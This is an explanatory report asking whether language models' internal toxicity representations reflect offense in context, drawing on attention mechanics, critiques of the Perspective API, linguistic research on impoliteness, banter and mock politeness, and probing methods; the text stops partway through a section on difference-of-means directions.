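# Do language models' internal concepts of offensiveness match how offense works in context?

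## The question and the background it needs

In machine learning, "toxicity" is the usual label for rude or disrespectful text that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers can predict this label from signals inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some methods for making the models safer use those signals. Offense, by contrast, is the harm or insult that a person in the situation takes, or would reasonably take, from what someone says, and it depends on more than the wording.

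Suppose Maya locks her keys in the car, and her oldest friend says, "You absolute idiot." Both of them laugh. The next morning, a driver says the same words to a pedestrian he has never met. Only the pedestrian has much reason to take offense. When a language model processes a written account of each scene, it builds a numerical representation of the insult. Is the part of that representation that researchers call toxicity lower for the friends than for the strangers? If it is the same, that part is closer to a detector of rude words, and a safety method built on it could suppress friendly teasing and let politely worded humiliation through.

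### How earlier words get into a representation

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each layer revises the list for every token. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the latest token's hidden state at the top of the stack to compute a probability for each token that could come next.

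At the bottom of the stack, the token "idiot" starts from the same numbers whoever is speaking. Attention, the step in each layer that mixes information between tokens, is what makes them differ. Stripped to its simplest form, as Jurafsky and Martin first present it, the attention output for the token at position *i* is a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

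Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the current list of numbers for token *j*, and the weights *α<sub>ij</sub>* are positive and add up to one. To set the weights, the model computes a "query" from token *i* and a "key" from each candidate token *j*. The better the two match, the larger token *j*'s weight. (In the full version, the model sums a transformed copy of each list, and many such "heads" run side by side, each with its own weights.) The layer adds the result to token *i*'s existing list. A small network then processes each token's list separately, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as refining what attention has gathered. In a standard model, attention is the only way information gets from one token to another, as *Sightline* (2026) points out, though some hybrid designs have other layers that also carry it across.

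If the text is "Her oldest friend laughed and said, 'You absolute idiot,'" the layers can weight "friend" and "laughed" heavily when they update the hidden state at "idiot", which can then differ from the one in the street scene. The architecture makes this possible, but only experiments can show whether a trained model does it and whether the difference reaches the part of the hidden state that researchers read as toxicity.

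Because the sum includes only positions *j* ≤ *i*, information flows only forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. Jurafsky and Martin use the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where the words up to "it" don't yet determine whether "it" refers to the chicken or the road. Likewise, in "'You absolute idiot,' said her oldest friend", the hidden state at "idiot" would be the same if the sentence had continued "said the stranger". Only the hidden states at later tokens can reflect the friendship.

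The result can therefore depend on which tokens a researcher measures. *False Sense of Security* (2025), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, mainly uses the hidden state of the last token at the last layer, a choice it says follows earlier work. That token can draw on the whole text. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) average the hidden states of all the tokens at each layer, which mixes the state at the insult with those at every other word. If a text names the relationship only after the rude word, a researcher who measures only at that word will find no effect of the relationship, even if it strongly affects the model's hidden states two tokens later.

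### A score, a verdict and a representation

When people say "the model thinks this is toxic," they may mean one of three things. The first is a score, the number an outside classifier gives to a text. The classifier is a separate program, so its score for the model's output doesn't directly measure what happened inside the model. The second is a verdict, the model's written answer when asked whether a remark is offensive. The third is a representation, which is what a researcher can recover from the model's hidden states, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from those states.

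These can disagree about the same remark. A classifier that receives only the words "You absolute idiot" must give Maya's friend and the driver the same score. If the model is given both scenes in full and asked about each, it may well answer that the friend is joking and the driver is not. A toxicity probe might still give both scenes the same high reading.

The best-documented gap between a model's verdicts and its internal representations concerns facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who a given person's spouse is, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability of the model calling an answer true,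 with scores from a linear classifier trained on its hidden states. The classifier did better by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) also reports that the correct answer can be identified from a model's internal encoding while the model keeps generating a wrong one.

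The 40% figure does not carry over to offense, because researchers can look up the correct answer to a question about someone's spouse or record label, whereas questions about offense often have no correct answer. But for offense too, a model's wrong verdict is weak evidence that it lacks the relevant information internally.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of finding a signal and wrongly assuming that it drives the model's answers. In the neighbouring subject of harmful requests, earlier work had found a direction in the space of hidden states that controls whether a model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a distinct direction for harmfulness. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing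 the model's judgement of harm. Because harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together in the data, the refusal direction could easily have been mistaken for the model's sense of harm.

A further problem with toxicity is that researchers often use toxicity scores to find a model's representation of it. Waldis and colleagues trained probes on more than 20 models to predict the ratings that Google's Perspective API gives to the same text. They measured how strongly a model encodes toxicity by the correlation between the probe's predictions and those ratings. A high correlation shows that the model's hidden states contain the information needed to reproduce Perspective's ratings, but how much this has to do with offense depends on what Perspective measures.

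### Toxicity and the Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers and platforms deal with abusive comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion, and this definition has become standard. Perspective takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a comment gets 0.9 for toxicity. Perspective can also rate a text for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content.

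Under this definition, toxicity depends partly on context, because whether someone leaves depends on who they are and how they take the remark. In practice, most of that context was lost. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of research with the tool, points out that it scores text without the sender, the target or the surrounding conversation. The survey also found that the instructions for the people who labelled the training data loosened the definition. They could label a comment toxic because it was rude or because it might drive people away, whereas the published wording requires both. Under that rule, the friend's "idiot" can be toxic even if nobody would leave because of it.

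Particular words can also raise the score of a comment that isn't rude. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" received a 32% probability of being toxic, against 3% for the same sentence with "French man". The score reflects the classifier's confidence that a comment is toxic, not how bad the comment is. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, so that confidence assumes an even split unlike that of any real forum.

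Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that the problem extends beyond one tool because a text by itself is never toxic. The same string can be abuse, affiliation or quotation depending on who says it, to whom, where and when. They define toxicity as a property of an event in which an audience perceives a violation of norms and feels stress because of it. Under this definition, a hostile message in Chinese would rate low if the recipient reads no Chinese, because it does not harm them. This seems too strict a standard for a language model, which has only the text and cannot observe anyone's stress. A fairer standard is whether the model's representation changes when the text gives enough information to change a reasonable reader's mind.

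Researchers came to rely on Perspective mostly for practical reasons. It was free and fast, it covered 18 languages, and Google backed it at a time when governments were pressing platforms to remove abuse. Once the main benchmarks had adopted it, anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 18 were general critiques, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other classifiers, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter language models' training data, and 61 to evaluate language models.

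Perspective too often flags African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in solidarity or pride). A developer who deletes whatever it flags removes many of the examples in which rough words do no harm, so a model trained on the rest has less evidence for telling harmful uses from harmless ones. That could make its internal concept of offensiveness depend more on the words and less on their context, though Hartmann and colleagues' survey and position paper does not test for this. If the developer also grades the finished model with Perspective, the grade cannot reveal the problem.

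The label has also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every update. RealToxicityPrompts is a widely used set of sentence openings for testing what models write next. When other researchers rescored it, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Two probes trained on Perspective scores from different years may therefore have been trained to predict different things.

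Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text so that researchers can still study them. Meanwhile, platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026). In the terms used above, moderation is moving from scores to verdicts. The older scores will remain in datasets and will still influence the probes that researchers trained on them.

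### What the internal concept might follow

One hypothesis is that a model's toxicity signal follows lexical cues, meaning words and phrases that predict a toxicity label whatever the context. The rival hypothesis is that it follows offense in context. For most text the two predict the same thing, and they come apart only where the wording and the relationship pull in different directions:

| Remark | Situation | If the signal follows words | If it follows offense |
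| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You absolute idiot" | Driver to a stranger | High | High |
| "You absolute idiot" | Old friends, both laughing | High | Low |
| "How brave of you to wear that" | Said to humiliate a colleague | Low | High |
| "Thank you for coming" | Host to a guest | Low | Low |

Rude words and real hostility tend to occur together in ordinary comments, so a probe that does well on those comments could be detecting either. Friendly insults and polite attacks are more informative because they separate the two. Linguists who study impoliteness have described both kinds of case at length.

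The answer may differ by type of toxicity. Waldis and colleagues found that threats depend on context, while sexually explicit content depends more on individual words. They also found that models encode toxicity strongly in the lower layers, where attention has had few chances to add information from the surrounding context. This fits the lexical hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because the probes were trained to predict a score that didn't account for the speakers' relationship.

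A model could also encode the rudeness of the words and the offense in the situation separately, while the usual tools find only the rudeness. This possibility may be the most important one for interpreting the research. A probe picks up whatever best predicts its labels. If people or programs labeled each comment in isolation, the labels hold almost no information about who was talking to whom, and training does not push the probe to use a signal for offense even if the hidden states contain one. The separate directions for harmfulness and refusal show that models can store two closely related properties separately. Hidden states can also carry more than vocabulary, at least on one task. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to sort users' requests by the capability they call for, and tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat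 a classifier that only counts words by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on which aspect of the request they had to identify.

If the intermediate possibility is right, the model could still represent the difference between Maya's friend and the driver even when a toxicity probe gives both the same reading. To test this, a researcher would have to vary the relationship while keeping the words fixed, and look for a signal inside the model that changes with the relationship.

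## How offense works between people: impoliteness, mock rudeness and banter

To vary the relationship in a test, a researcher first has to know which parts of it matter. Maya's friend knows her well, likes her and would lose something by hurting her. None of this is true of the driver and the pedestrian, and any of these differences might explain why only Maya laughs. Linguists in pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, have spent about fifty years trying to separate these factors.

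### Face and what threatens it

Most of this work starts from face, the public self-image that a person claims in interaction and that others can support or attack. The sociologist Erving Goffman brought the idea into academic use, and Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on it. They split face into two desires. Positive face is the desire to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the desire to act without being imposed on. An insult threatens positive face, while an order or a threat goes against negative face. Brown and Levinson called all of these face-threatening acts. Even a compliment can be one if it makes you feel that the speaker wants what you have.

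Nobody can get through a day without threatening someone's face, so people soften what they say. Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers judge how much softening an act needs by adding up three things:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

*W<sub>x</sub>* is the weight of the act *x*, *D* is the social distance between the speaker *S* and the hearer *H*, *P* is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and *R<sub>x</sub>* is how big an imposition the act is in that culture. Distance, power and imposition are all low when you borrow a pen from your sister, and all high when you ask a new boss for a loan. The heavier the act, the more indirect the speaker should be. The speaker can be blunt with a light act, but needs friendliness, an apology or a hint for a heavier one, and should avoid the heaviest acts altogether.

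The three quantities have no agreed units, so the sum works best as a list of what matters. It also doesn't fully account for offense. Because *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, a manager's insult to a trainee counts as a fairly light act. That is about right for the risk the manager runs, but it leaves out how the trainee feels. Low distance explains why Maya's friend can skip the courtesies, but it doesn't explain why calling her an idiot might bring the two of them closer.

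Scholars of non-Western cultures also objected that Brown and Levinson's concept of face covers an individual, with personal achievements and possessions, but leaves out the face of a group. *Impoliteness and hate speech* recounts that Helen Spencer-Oatey later proposed a "social identity face" to cover group membership. Group face matters for slurs because an insult aimed at someone's ethnicity can hurt people the speaker has never met. The offense therefore depends on more than the relationship between the two people talking.

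### From the speaker's intention to the hearer's perception

Politeness theory mostly describes how people avoid conflict. In *Towards an anatomy of impoliteness*, the linguist Jonathan Culpeper (1996) built a framework that parallels Brown and Levinson's but describes strategies for attacking face. He lists them in *Strategies*, a Lancaster University page. A speaker can attack positive face by calling someone names, swearing, snubbing them, shutting them out of an activity or picking a topic known to be sensitive. Attacks on negative face include frightening, ridiculing, belittling or interrupting someone, or asking about things too intimate for the relationship. A speaker can also imply the attack, be polite in an obviously insincere way, or withhold politeness where the other person expects it, for example by not thanking someone for a present.

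Only a few of these strategies rely on particular words. A program that looks for rude words will find swearing and name-calling, and perhaps threats. It will miss a woman calling her own brother "Mr. Hughes", which is on Culpeper's list because formal titles create distance in a close relationship. It will also miss a failure to say thank you, which no list of words can detect.

The presence of a strategy doesn't prove that anyone took offense either. Culpeper says the "most heinous crime" in this kind of analysis is to count strategies and assume that each one is impolite, since name-calling may be banter. Bluntness is also an unreliable measure of offense. Brown and Levinson's theory suggests that "Leave" should offend more than "Would you mind leaving?", while an argument by the linguist Geoffrey Leech implies that an indirect insult hurts more than a direct one. Culpeper's study found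 that fairly direct and fairly indirect impoliteness both tended to cause more offense, and other research found that the pattern depends on whether the people are close.

In Culpeper's early account, impoliteness was behaviour that a speaker designed to attack face. By 2005 he also counted cases in which the hearer perceives an intentional attack, whether or not the speaker meant one. His 2011 definition, which *A corpus-based exploration of British English impoliteness formulae* (Culpeper, van Dorst and Gillings, 2025) still uses, treats impoliteness as a negative attitude towards behaviour in a particular context. People hold that attitude when the behaviour conflicts with what they expect, want or think ought to happen. The behaviour must also offend at least one person, or others must presume that it does.

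Researchers disagree about whether offense depends on the speaker's intention, the hearer's reaction or both. Bączkowska (2021) reviews the positions in *You're too thick to change the station*, a study of insults on Twitter. Derek Bousfield holds that impoliteness requires the speaker to intend a threat to face and the hearer to perceive one. Others point out that people insult each other by accident, through ignorance or cultural differences. Christopher Hom and Robert May hold that a term isn't offensive if nobody takes offense. Bączkowska separates attempted insults, which the target doesn't find offensive, from genuine ones, which the target does.

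Defining offense entirely by the target's reaction has awkward results. Abuse that a man shrugs off because he is used to it would count only as an attempted insult, and a remark he didn't hear wouldn't be an insult at all. The word "presumed" in Culpeper's definition helps with this problem, which is also why the definition at the start of this report includes what a person would reasonably find offensive. But reasonable people differ about what is offensive. Haugh (2010), in *When is an email really offensive?*, examined a message to a student that led to a lecturer at the University of Auckland losing his job. People argued in public over whether it was merely angry and intemperate or actually offensive and racist, although they had read the same text and knew roughly the same facts about who had sent it to whom. In a case like that, there may be no single right answer for a model to represent,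 and we could at most ask that its representation fall somewhere between those of clearly offensive and clearly inoffensive messages.

### Are some expressions rude in themselves?

The dominant view among linguists is that no expression is polite or impolite in itself. If offense depends that heavily on context, a detector of rude words seems hopeless. Culpeper and colleagues think this view goes too far, and they make the best available case for treating particular words as cues to offense.

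They start by noting that people can rate how rude an expression is without any context, which would be odd if rudeness depended entirely on context. They also doubt that anyone could work out the rudeness of every remark afresh mid-conversation, so they think people need defaults. Here they draw on the linguist Marina Terkourafi, who argues that we store an expression together with the situations in which we usually meet it. On this view, even on its own "fuck you" evokes its typical context, and how strongly it does so depends on how often the speaker or hearer has met the phrase there. Context can still overrule the default, as when someone says "thank you" sarcastically.

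Grammatical patterns, like words, can be insulting by default. "You" followed by a noun is a standard way to insult someone in English, and people tend to hear an insult even when the noun is harmless, as in "you theoretician", or isn't a real word, as in the Dutch-sounding "jij blug". A list of swear words would miss these insults. Van Olmen, Andersson and Culpeper (2023), in *Inherent linguistic impoliteness*, studied the pattern in English, Dutch and Polish and found its tie to impoliteness strongest in Polish, though there were exceptions.

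Culpeper and colleagues tested how reliable such defaults are in real talk, using a catalogue of British rudeness from Culpeper's *Conventionalized impoliteness formulae* (2010). It covers insults, dismissals, threats, curses and several other types. They wrote search patterns for each type and ran them on 11.5 million words of recorded British conversation. Eight patterns worked well enough to keep, and these found 1,502 examples. Three coders then judged a sample of 231, 33 for each of seven patterns (the eighth had only four examples).

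| Formula | Share of uses judged impolite |
|---|---|
| "Shut up" | 90.9% |
| "Fuck off", "piss off", "shove off" | 87.9% |
| "Go away" | 72.7% |
| "You" plus an insult ("you moron") | 63.6% |
| "Fuck you", "damn you" | 45.5% |
| "Get lost", "get out" | 42.4% |
| "You are" plus an insult ("you're such an idiot") | 39.4% |

Overall, 63.2% of the examples were impolite, so the words clearly carry information. Swearing added surprisingly little. Fewer than half of the examples of "fuck you" or "damn you" were impolite, and all but one of them contained "fuck". "Go away", which has no taboo word, was impolite much more often. Culpeper and colleagues suspect that "fuck" has become weaker.

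The 63.2% also overstates how reliably wording signals sincere rudeness. The study kept a pattern only if more than 30% of its first 50 hits looked impolite. The pattern for complaints like "that's terrible" returned 19,538 hits and was dropped because so few of them were rude to anyone. The coders also counted banter as impolite, because banter only works if everyone can see that the words are rude, and they counted people retelling or imagining someone else's rudeness. At least one coder marked 38 of the 231 examples as banter and 63 as talk about rudeness, but all three agreed on only 6 and 35. Subtracting these from the 146 examples that the coders judged impolite leaves between a fifth and a half of the sample as sincere rudeness toward someone in the conversation. Even the most dependable impolite phrases in British English may well be used more often for other purposes than to attack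 someone in the conversation.

The three coders first worked from a spreadsheet that had lost its speaker labels, and all of them reported trouble interpreting some of the examples. When they started again with the speakers and surrounding talk restored, they agreed well on what was impolite but still poorly on what was banter. They attributed this partly to having no tone of voice, no gestures and little knowledge of how the speakers usually talked. Someone labelling an isolated comment for a toxicity dataset has even less context than the coders had with that first spreadsheet.

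So a high offensiveness reading for "you absolute idiot", before the context is considered, is not an error. The model has learned roughly the default that Terkourafi describes, and from the same kind of evidence, which is how often the phrase appears in hostile settings. The comparison between words and offense depends on whether the rest of the text can override that default.

### Obviously rude and obviously untrue

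People overrule the default most thoroughly in mock rudeness, which Culpeper (1996) defines as wording that is impolite on the surface but that the people involved understand is not meant to offend. The main accounts of how they come to understand this differ considerably, and each implies something different for a model to detect.

Leech proposed in his 1983 Banter Principle that hearers work out by reasoning that an insult is friendly. A speaker shows solidarity by saying something that is both obviously rude to the hearer and obviously untrue. The hearer sees that the speaker can't believe it and concludes that he must mean something polite and true. Leech also thought that close friends need politeness less than strangers do, so dropping it can itself be a sign of closeness.

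Some experimental evidence supports this. Culpeper and colleagues cite work by Nikos Vergis in which people who judged a speaker to be less sincere also tended to hear his rude remarks as teasing and friendly. Harsh remarks between people who were close didn't come across as hostile. So hearers can tell that a remark isn't serious when the words clash with what both people know. If the hearer suspects that the speaker means it, this inference fails. "You're getting fat" works as teasing with a thin friend but may fail badly with one who has been worrying about his weight.

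Maya's case shows the limits of the principle. She has just locked her keys in the car, so "you absolute idiot" isn't plainly false. Her friend doesn't feel the contempt that the words would normally express, but to see that, Maya needs to know what her friend thinks of her. Some abuse doesn't need this inference. The Greek phrase *re malaka* contains a term of abuse, but among young men who are close it has become a conventional way of showing solidarity, so they take it as friendly by default.

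Haugh and Bousfield (2012), in *Mock impoliteness, jocular mockery and jocular abuse in Australian and British English*, focus less on the hearer's reasoning than on what people do together. They examined two kinds of banter in conversations among men in Australia and the north-west of England. Jocular mockery plays down something that matters to a person. If a man boasts about his cooking and a friend replies, "Yes, the fire brigade loved it," the friend is mocking him without using rude words. Jocular abuse uses insults playfully, as in "you daft old sod". Haugh and Bousfield argue that such remarks often lead people to judge potentially impolite behaviour as non-impolite, which is different from judging it polite. They trace this judgement to a shared ethos that values not taking yourself too seriously. Leech holds that the insult conveys a hidden compliment, but in Haugh and Bousfield's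 account it may convey no compliment and simply be fun.

An exchange of jocular mockery has a trigger, a frame and a response. Maíz-Arévalo (2015) used this scheme in *Jocular mockery in computer-mediated communication* to analyse 116 Facebook exchanges, about half of them British and half Spanish. Bragging was the trigger in both groups. The frame marks the remark as a joke, and people who can't see each other smile can do this with emoticons, capitals, repeated letters and exclamation marks. The target can then ignore the mockery, reject it or go along with it, for instance by laughing or repeating the joke. Both groups mostly took the mockery well, although Maíz-Arévalo had expected the Spanish users to ignore or reject it more often than the British users, because linguists strongly associate this humour with English-speaking culture.

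In this account, banter fails when the target doesn't join in. If they protest or go quiet, the remark is no longer quite the joke it was meant to be. The reply is therefore some of the best evidence a reader has of whether an insult worked as banter. But it comes after the insult, so only a model's hidden states at later tokens can reflect it.

### Insults as a game and insults as a duty

Friends who tease each other have to improvise their signals, but some communities have established rules for trading insults. Labov (1972), in *Rules for ritual insults*, described "sounding", also known as playing the dozens, among Black adolescents in Harlem. Players trade insults in front of an audience, usually about each other's relatives and often in a set form (your mother is so old that...). Under Labov's rule, an insult counts as ritual when the hearer believes that the speaker doesn't think it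 is true, and that the speaker knows the hearer knows this. The hearer is then expected to reply with another insult, preferably a better one.

The fixed form and absurd content signal that the insult is part of a game. Nobody expects a boy to deny that his mother taught Moses to read, but if he is told that she drinks, and she does, he may well deny it and so leave the game. Bączkowska mentions a related finding by Marjorie Goodwin, who saw teenage girls use plainly untrue insults to relax the mood when a quarrel was about to start.

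Labov concluded that personal insults, the kind that might be true, are not part of the game of verbal dueling. Kochman, in *The boundary between play and nonplay in black verbal dueling*, argues that Labov drew the line in the wrong place and that other researchers who relied on Labov's analysis repeated the mistake. If Kochman is right, a true insult can still be play, so an outsider can't tell whether an insult is play by checking whether it is true.

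*Appendix II. The Discourse of Disputation* describes insult contests in Guyana called "busin". After one woman has treated another as less than an equal, the two take turns revealing more and more embarrassing details about each other, including their affairs, until one gives up. Busin has rules and turns, much like sounding, but it presupposes that the charges are true or at least plausible, and strangers can't take part because they wouldn't know enough. The women presumably mean to hurt each other, so a text can have every formal mark of ritual insult and still be a fight. The contest also depends on the two women knowing each other well, which is the same thing that makes Maya's friend harmless.

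Anthropologists have described a still stronger kind of licence in "joking relationships", which Alfred Radcliffe-Brown analysed in 1940. Custom allows one person to tease or mock another, who must not take offense, and in some cases the other may tease back. These relationships often link people whose ties are close but liable to strain, such as in-laws, and in West Africa they also link whole clans. In Bushbuckridge, South Africa, custom let people joke, especially about sex, only with those they were allowed to see naked.

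The relationship marks such a remark as a joke in advance, so the wording, tone and content don't have to. The joking fails when someone says the same thing to the wrong relative, such as one whom custom requires him to address with great restraint. It can also fail when the target takes offense, in which case the target has broken the rule. To interpret the remark correctly in a written account, a reader has to know both that the two people are, for example, brothers-in-law and what that means where they live. A model that has learned only how English-speaking friends behave might process the words "brother-in-law" and still draw the wrong conclusion.

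### When banter offends

People can take offense at teasing even in friendly groups that tease all the time. Haugh (2010), in *Jocular mockery, (dis)affiliation and face*, treats mockery as something that can bring people together or push them apart, and looks at its effect on the relationship as it develops, not only on one person's self-image. A tease that seemed fine at first may do damage when it is repeated.

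Unequal power is the most common reason to distrust laughter. A trainee may laugh at the manager's joke because it's funny or because not laughing would be risky. Culpeper pointed out in 1996 that powerful people have more freedom to be impolite because they can stop others from answering back or punish them if they do. Brown and Levinson's sum leaves this out. One check is whether the trainee could say the same thing to the manager and get a laugh. Some joking relationships are one-sided by custom, so the check isn't perfect, but it would catch many cases in an ordinary office. Laughter can mislead even among equals. Paul Drew found in the 1980s that people often answer a tease seriously, to set the record straight, while showing that they have understood the joke.

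Bystanders also affect whether a remark offends. In the 2012 series of *Big Brother* in Australia and Britain, housemates often thought badly of teasing that was meant to amuse the others at the target's expense, or that came without affection. A remark that is harmless between two friends in private can humiliate one of them in front of her new colleagues. Haugh and Bousfield also note that people in a group may judge the same remark differently, and that their judgements build up over the conversation. The target and a bystander may therefore disagree about whether it was offensive. Bączkowska, following Dániel Kádár, adds the outsider who studies the exchange afterwards and may disagree with everyone who was there. Annotators and language models that read a transcript are outsiders in this sense.

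A speaker who says "only joking" is claiming that they didn't intend to hurt, which nobody else can check directly. If impoliteness requires intention, as Bousfield holds, the claim settles the matter when it is true and is hard to refute when it is false. It settles much less under Culpeper's later definition, because a remark can go against what the target reasonably expected whatever the speaker intended. In practice, people look at whether the speaker has been teased in return and taken it well, whether the joke touched on something the target is known to be sensitive about, and whether the speaker stopped when asked. The phrase can also mislead a language model. "Just kidding" is a lexical cue for harmlessness, just as "idiot" is a cue for toxicity, and a model that rated remarks as less offensive whenever they came with the phrase would still be relying on wording rather than context.

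### Polite words that attack

Mock politeness is the reverse of mock rudeness, using polite wording to make an offensive point. Culpeper first described it as politeness so obviously insincere that it stays on the surface, and he equated it with sarcasm. Taylor (2015), in *Beyond sarcasm*, studied how members of a British online forum perform mock politeness and how they talk about it. Both were more varied than earlier research had suggested, and Taylor argues against equating mock politeness with sarcasm. Her later work describes it as a mismatch that leads the hearer to infer something impolite.

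Polite words can be insulting when they don't fit the facts, as when someone says "Well done" to a guest who has just broken a glass. They can also be insulting when they don't fit the relationship, as when someone calls their brother "Mr. Hughes". A colleague who explains your own job to you in a kind voice may be sincere and still insult you, though whether the politeness is then "mock" is debatable. Culpeper would call this condescension. A classifier that looks only at the wording would miss the insult in all these cases because the wording is polite.

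Polite phrases can acquire a hostile default meaning. British forum users sometimes end unhelpful replies with "HTH" ("hope that helps"), and Chinese users sometimes use *hehe*, a written laugh, in a similar way. Most uses of both are still friendly, but readers notice the unfriendly ones, and the phrases are slowly becoming conventional put-downs in some settings. A moderator who added "HTH" to a list of rude expressions would mostly flag people who were trying to help.

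Mock rudeness and mock politeness have something in common that could confuse an experiment. In both, the wording doesn't fit the situation, and the reader has to notice this to understand the remark. A signal inside a model that responded only to the misfit would go up for Maya's friend and also for the sarcastic "Well done". That would be a representation of something like irony, and it would be no guide to offense, since the misfit removes the offense in the first case and creates it in the second. To tell them apart, a reader needs to work out what the speaker feels towards the target. (How well language models do this when asked is a matter for a later section.)

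The four combinations of wording and outcome are easiest to compare when each row keeps the words the same and changes only the situation. Closeness, power, audience and what the target already knows all affect the outcome in each cell, and a change in one can cancel the effect of the others.

| | Someone takes offense | Nobody takes offense |
|---|---|---|
| **Rude wording:** "You're hopeless." | A manager says it to a trainee in front of the whole office. The trainee has made a real mistake, can't answer back and has never joked with the manager. | A woman says it to her sister, who has burnt the toast again. They are alone, they insult each other most mornings, and the sister replies, "Learned from the best." |
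| **Polite wording:** "Hope that helps!" | A forum user writes it under a basic explanation, addressed to someone who had just said she teaches the subject. The two have been arguing all day and others are reading. | A stranger writes it under the same explanation, addressed to a beginner who had asked for one. They have no history, and the beginner thanks him. |

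## How a toxicity concept is read out of a model

The numbers in a language model's hidden state don't come with names, so a researcher who wants to find toxicity among them has to supply a definition. This may be a set of labelled comments, pairs of rude and harmless texts, or a list of bad words. The extraction method then turns the definition into a direction or a set of features. If a woman in a scene tells her sister "You're hopeless" and the definition leaves out their relationship, the resulting direction or features may well leave it out too.

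### Linear probes

A linear probe takes a hidden state *h* and returns a probability that the text is toxic:

$$p(\text{toxic}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights *w* form a list as long as the hidden state. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and uses *σ* to convert the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. After training, *w* can serve as a toxicity direction, because the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the probe's probability that the text is toxic.

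The labels often come from another program. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, asked Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, to respond to toxic forum comments. They averaged the hidden states over each reply's tokens. A classifier from Detoxify, a free toxicity-scoring library, rated each reply, and one that scored 0.5 or more counted as a toxic example. They fitted probes on 500 such examples at each of the model's 34 layers and kept layer 20, where the probe worked best.

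A probe trained this way learns the classifier's standard for toxicity, including its mistakes, just as one trained on Perspective's ratings does. Here the classifier scored only the reply, without the comment that prompted it. If a woman jokes that she has burnt the toast again and the model replies, "You're hopeless," the reply gets the same label as it would if she were in distress, even if the model's hidden states encode her joking tone.

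Wehner and Fritz then used the probe to make the model less toxic. They sampled five replies to each of 10,000 comments and trained the model to prefer the reply the probe rated lowest over the one it rated highest. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, while using the classifier in place of the probe lowered it to 11%. Neither version noticeably worsened the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. These figures come from a single run. The classifier that had labelled the probe's training data also judged the replies, so the figures reflect how well the probe copied the classifier more than they reflect offense.

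Researchers can also trace a probe's score back through the model to see what produces it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the small network in each layer with an approximation made of features that each fire on a particular kind of text, then looked for the features that best predicted the probe's score. For toxicity, two features in the first layer provided most of the predictive signal. One, present for about half the prompts, fires on language that belittles someone's intelligence or sanity. The other fires on strong swear words and slurs.

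"Idiot" is the sort of word that should activate the first of these features. At that depth, the model has had only one round of attention to bring in the rest of the sentence, so the feature can reflect little about who is speaking. The finding matters more because Palit and colleagues chose paired data that they hoped would separate toxic intent from surface keywords. Context may still have some influence in later layers, but the probe apparently needed little of it to do well on their data.

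They warn that a probe can pick up style instead of the intended concept when the two are correlated in the labels. Something similar seems to have happened with their sentiment probe. Its most informative feature fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it was probably responding to film reviews in general.

The toxicity probe also had little connection with what the model wrote next. When Palit and colleagues disabled the features that fed only the probe, the average toxicity score fell from 103 to 41, but the next token never changed. When they disabled the features that fed only the next token, that token changed every time, but the toxicity score barely moved. A direction that predicts toxicity well can therefore be a poor tool for preventing toxic output.

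### Difference of means

A researcher can also skip the training and subtract one average from another:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{toxic}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{non-toxic}})$$

To score a new text, you multiply its hidden state by *v* entry by entry and add up the products. To steer the model away from toxicity, you subtract some multiple of *v* from its hidden states while it writes. The method takes little compute, but its results depend almost entirely on which texts are used to compute *v*.

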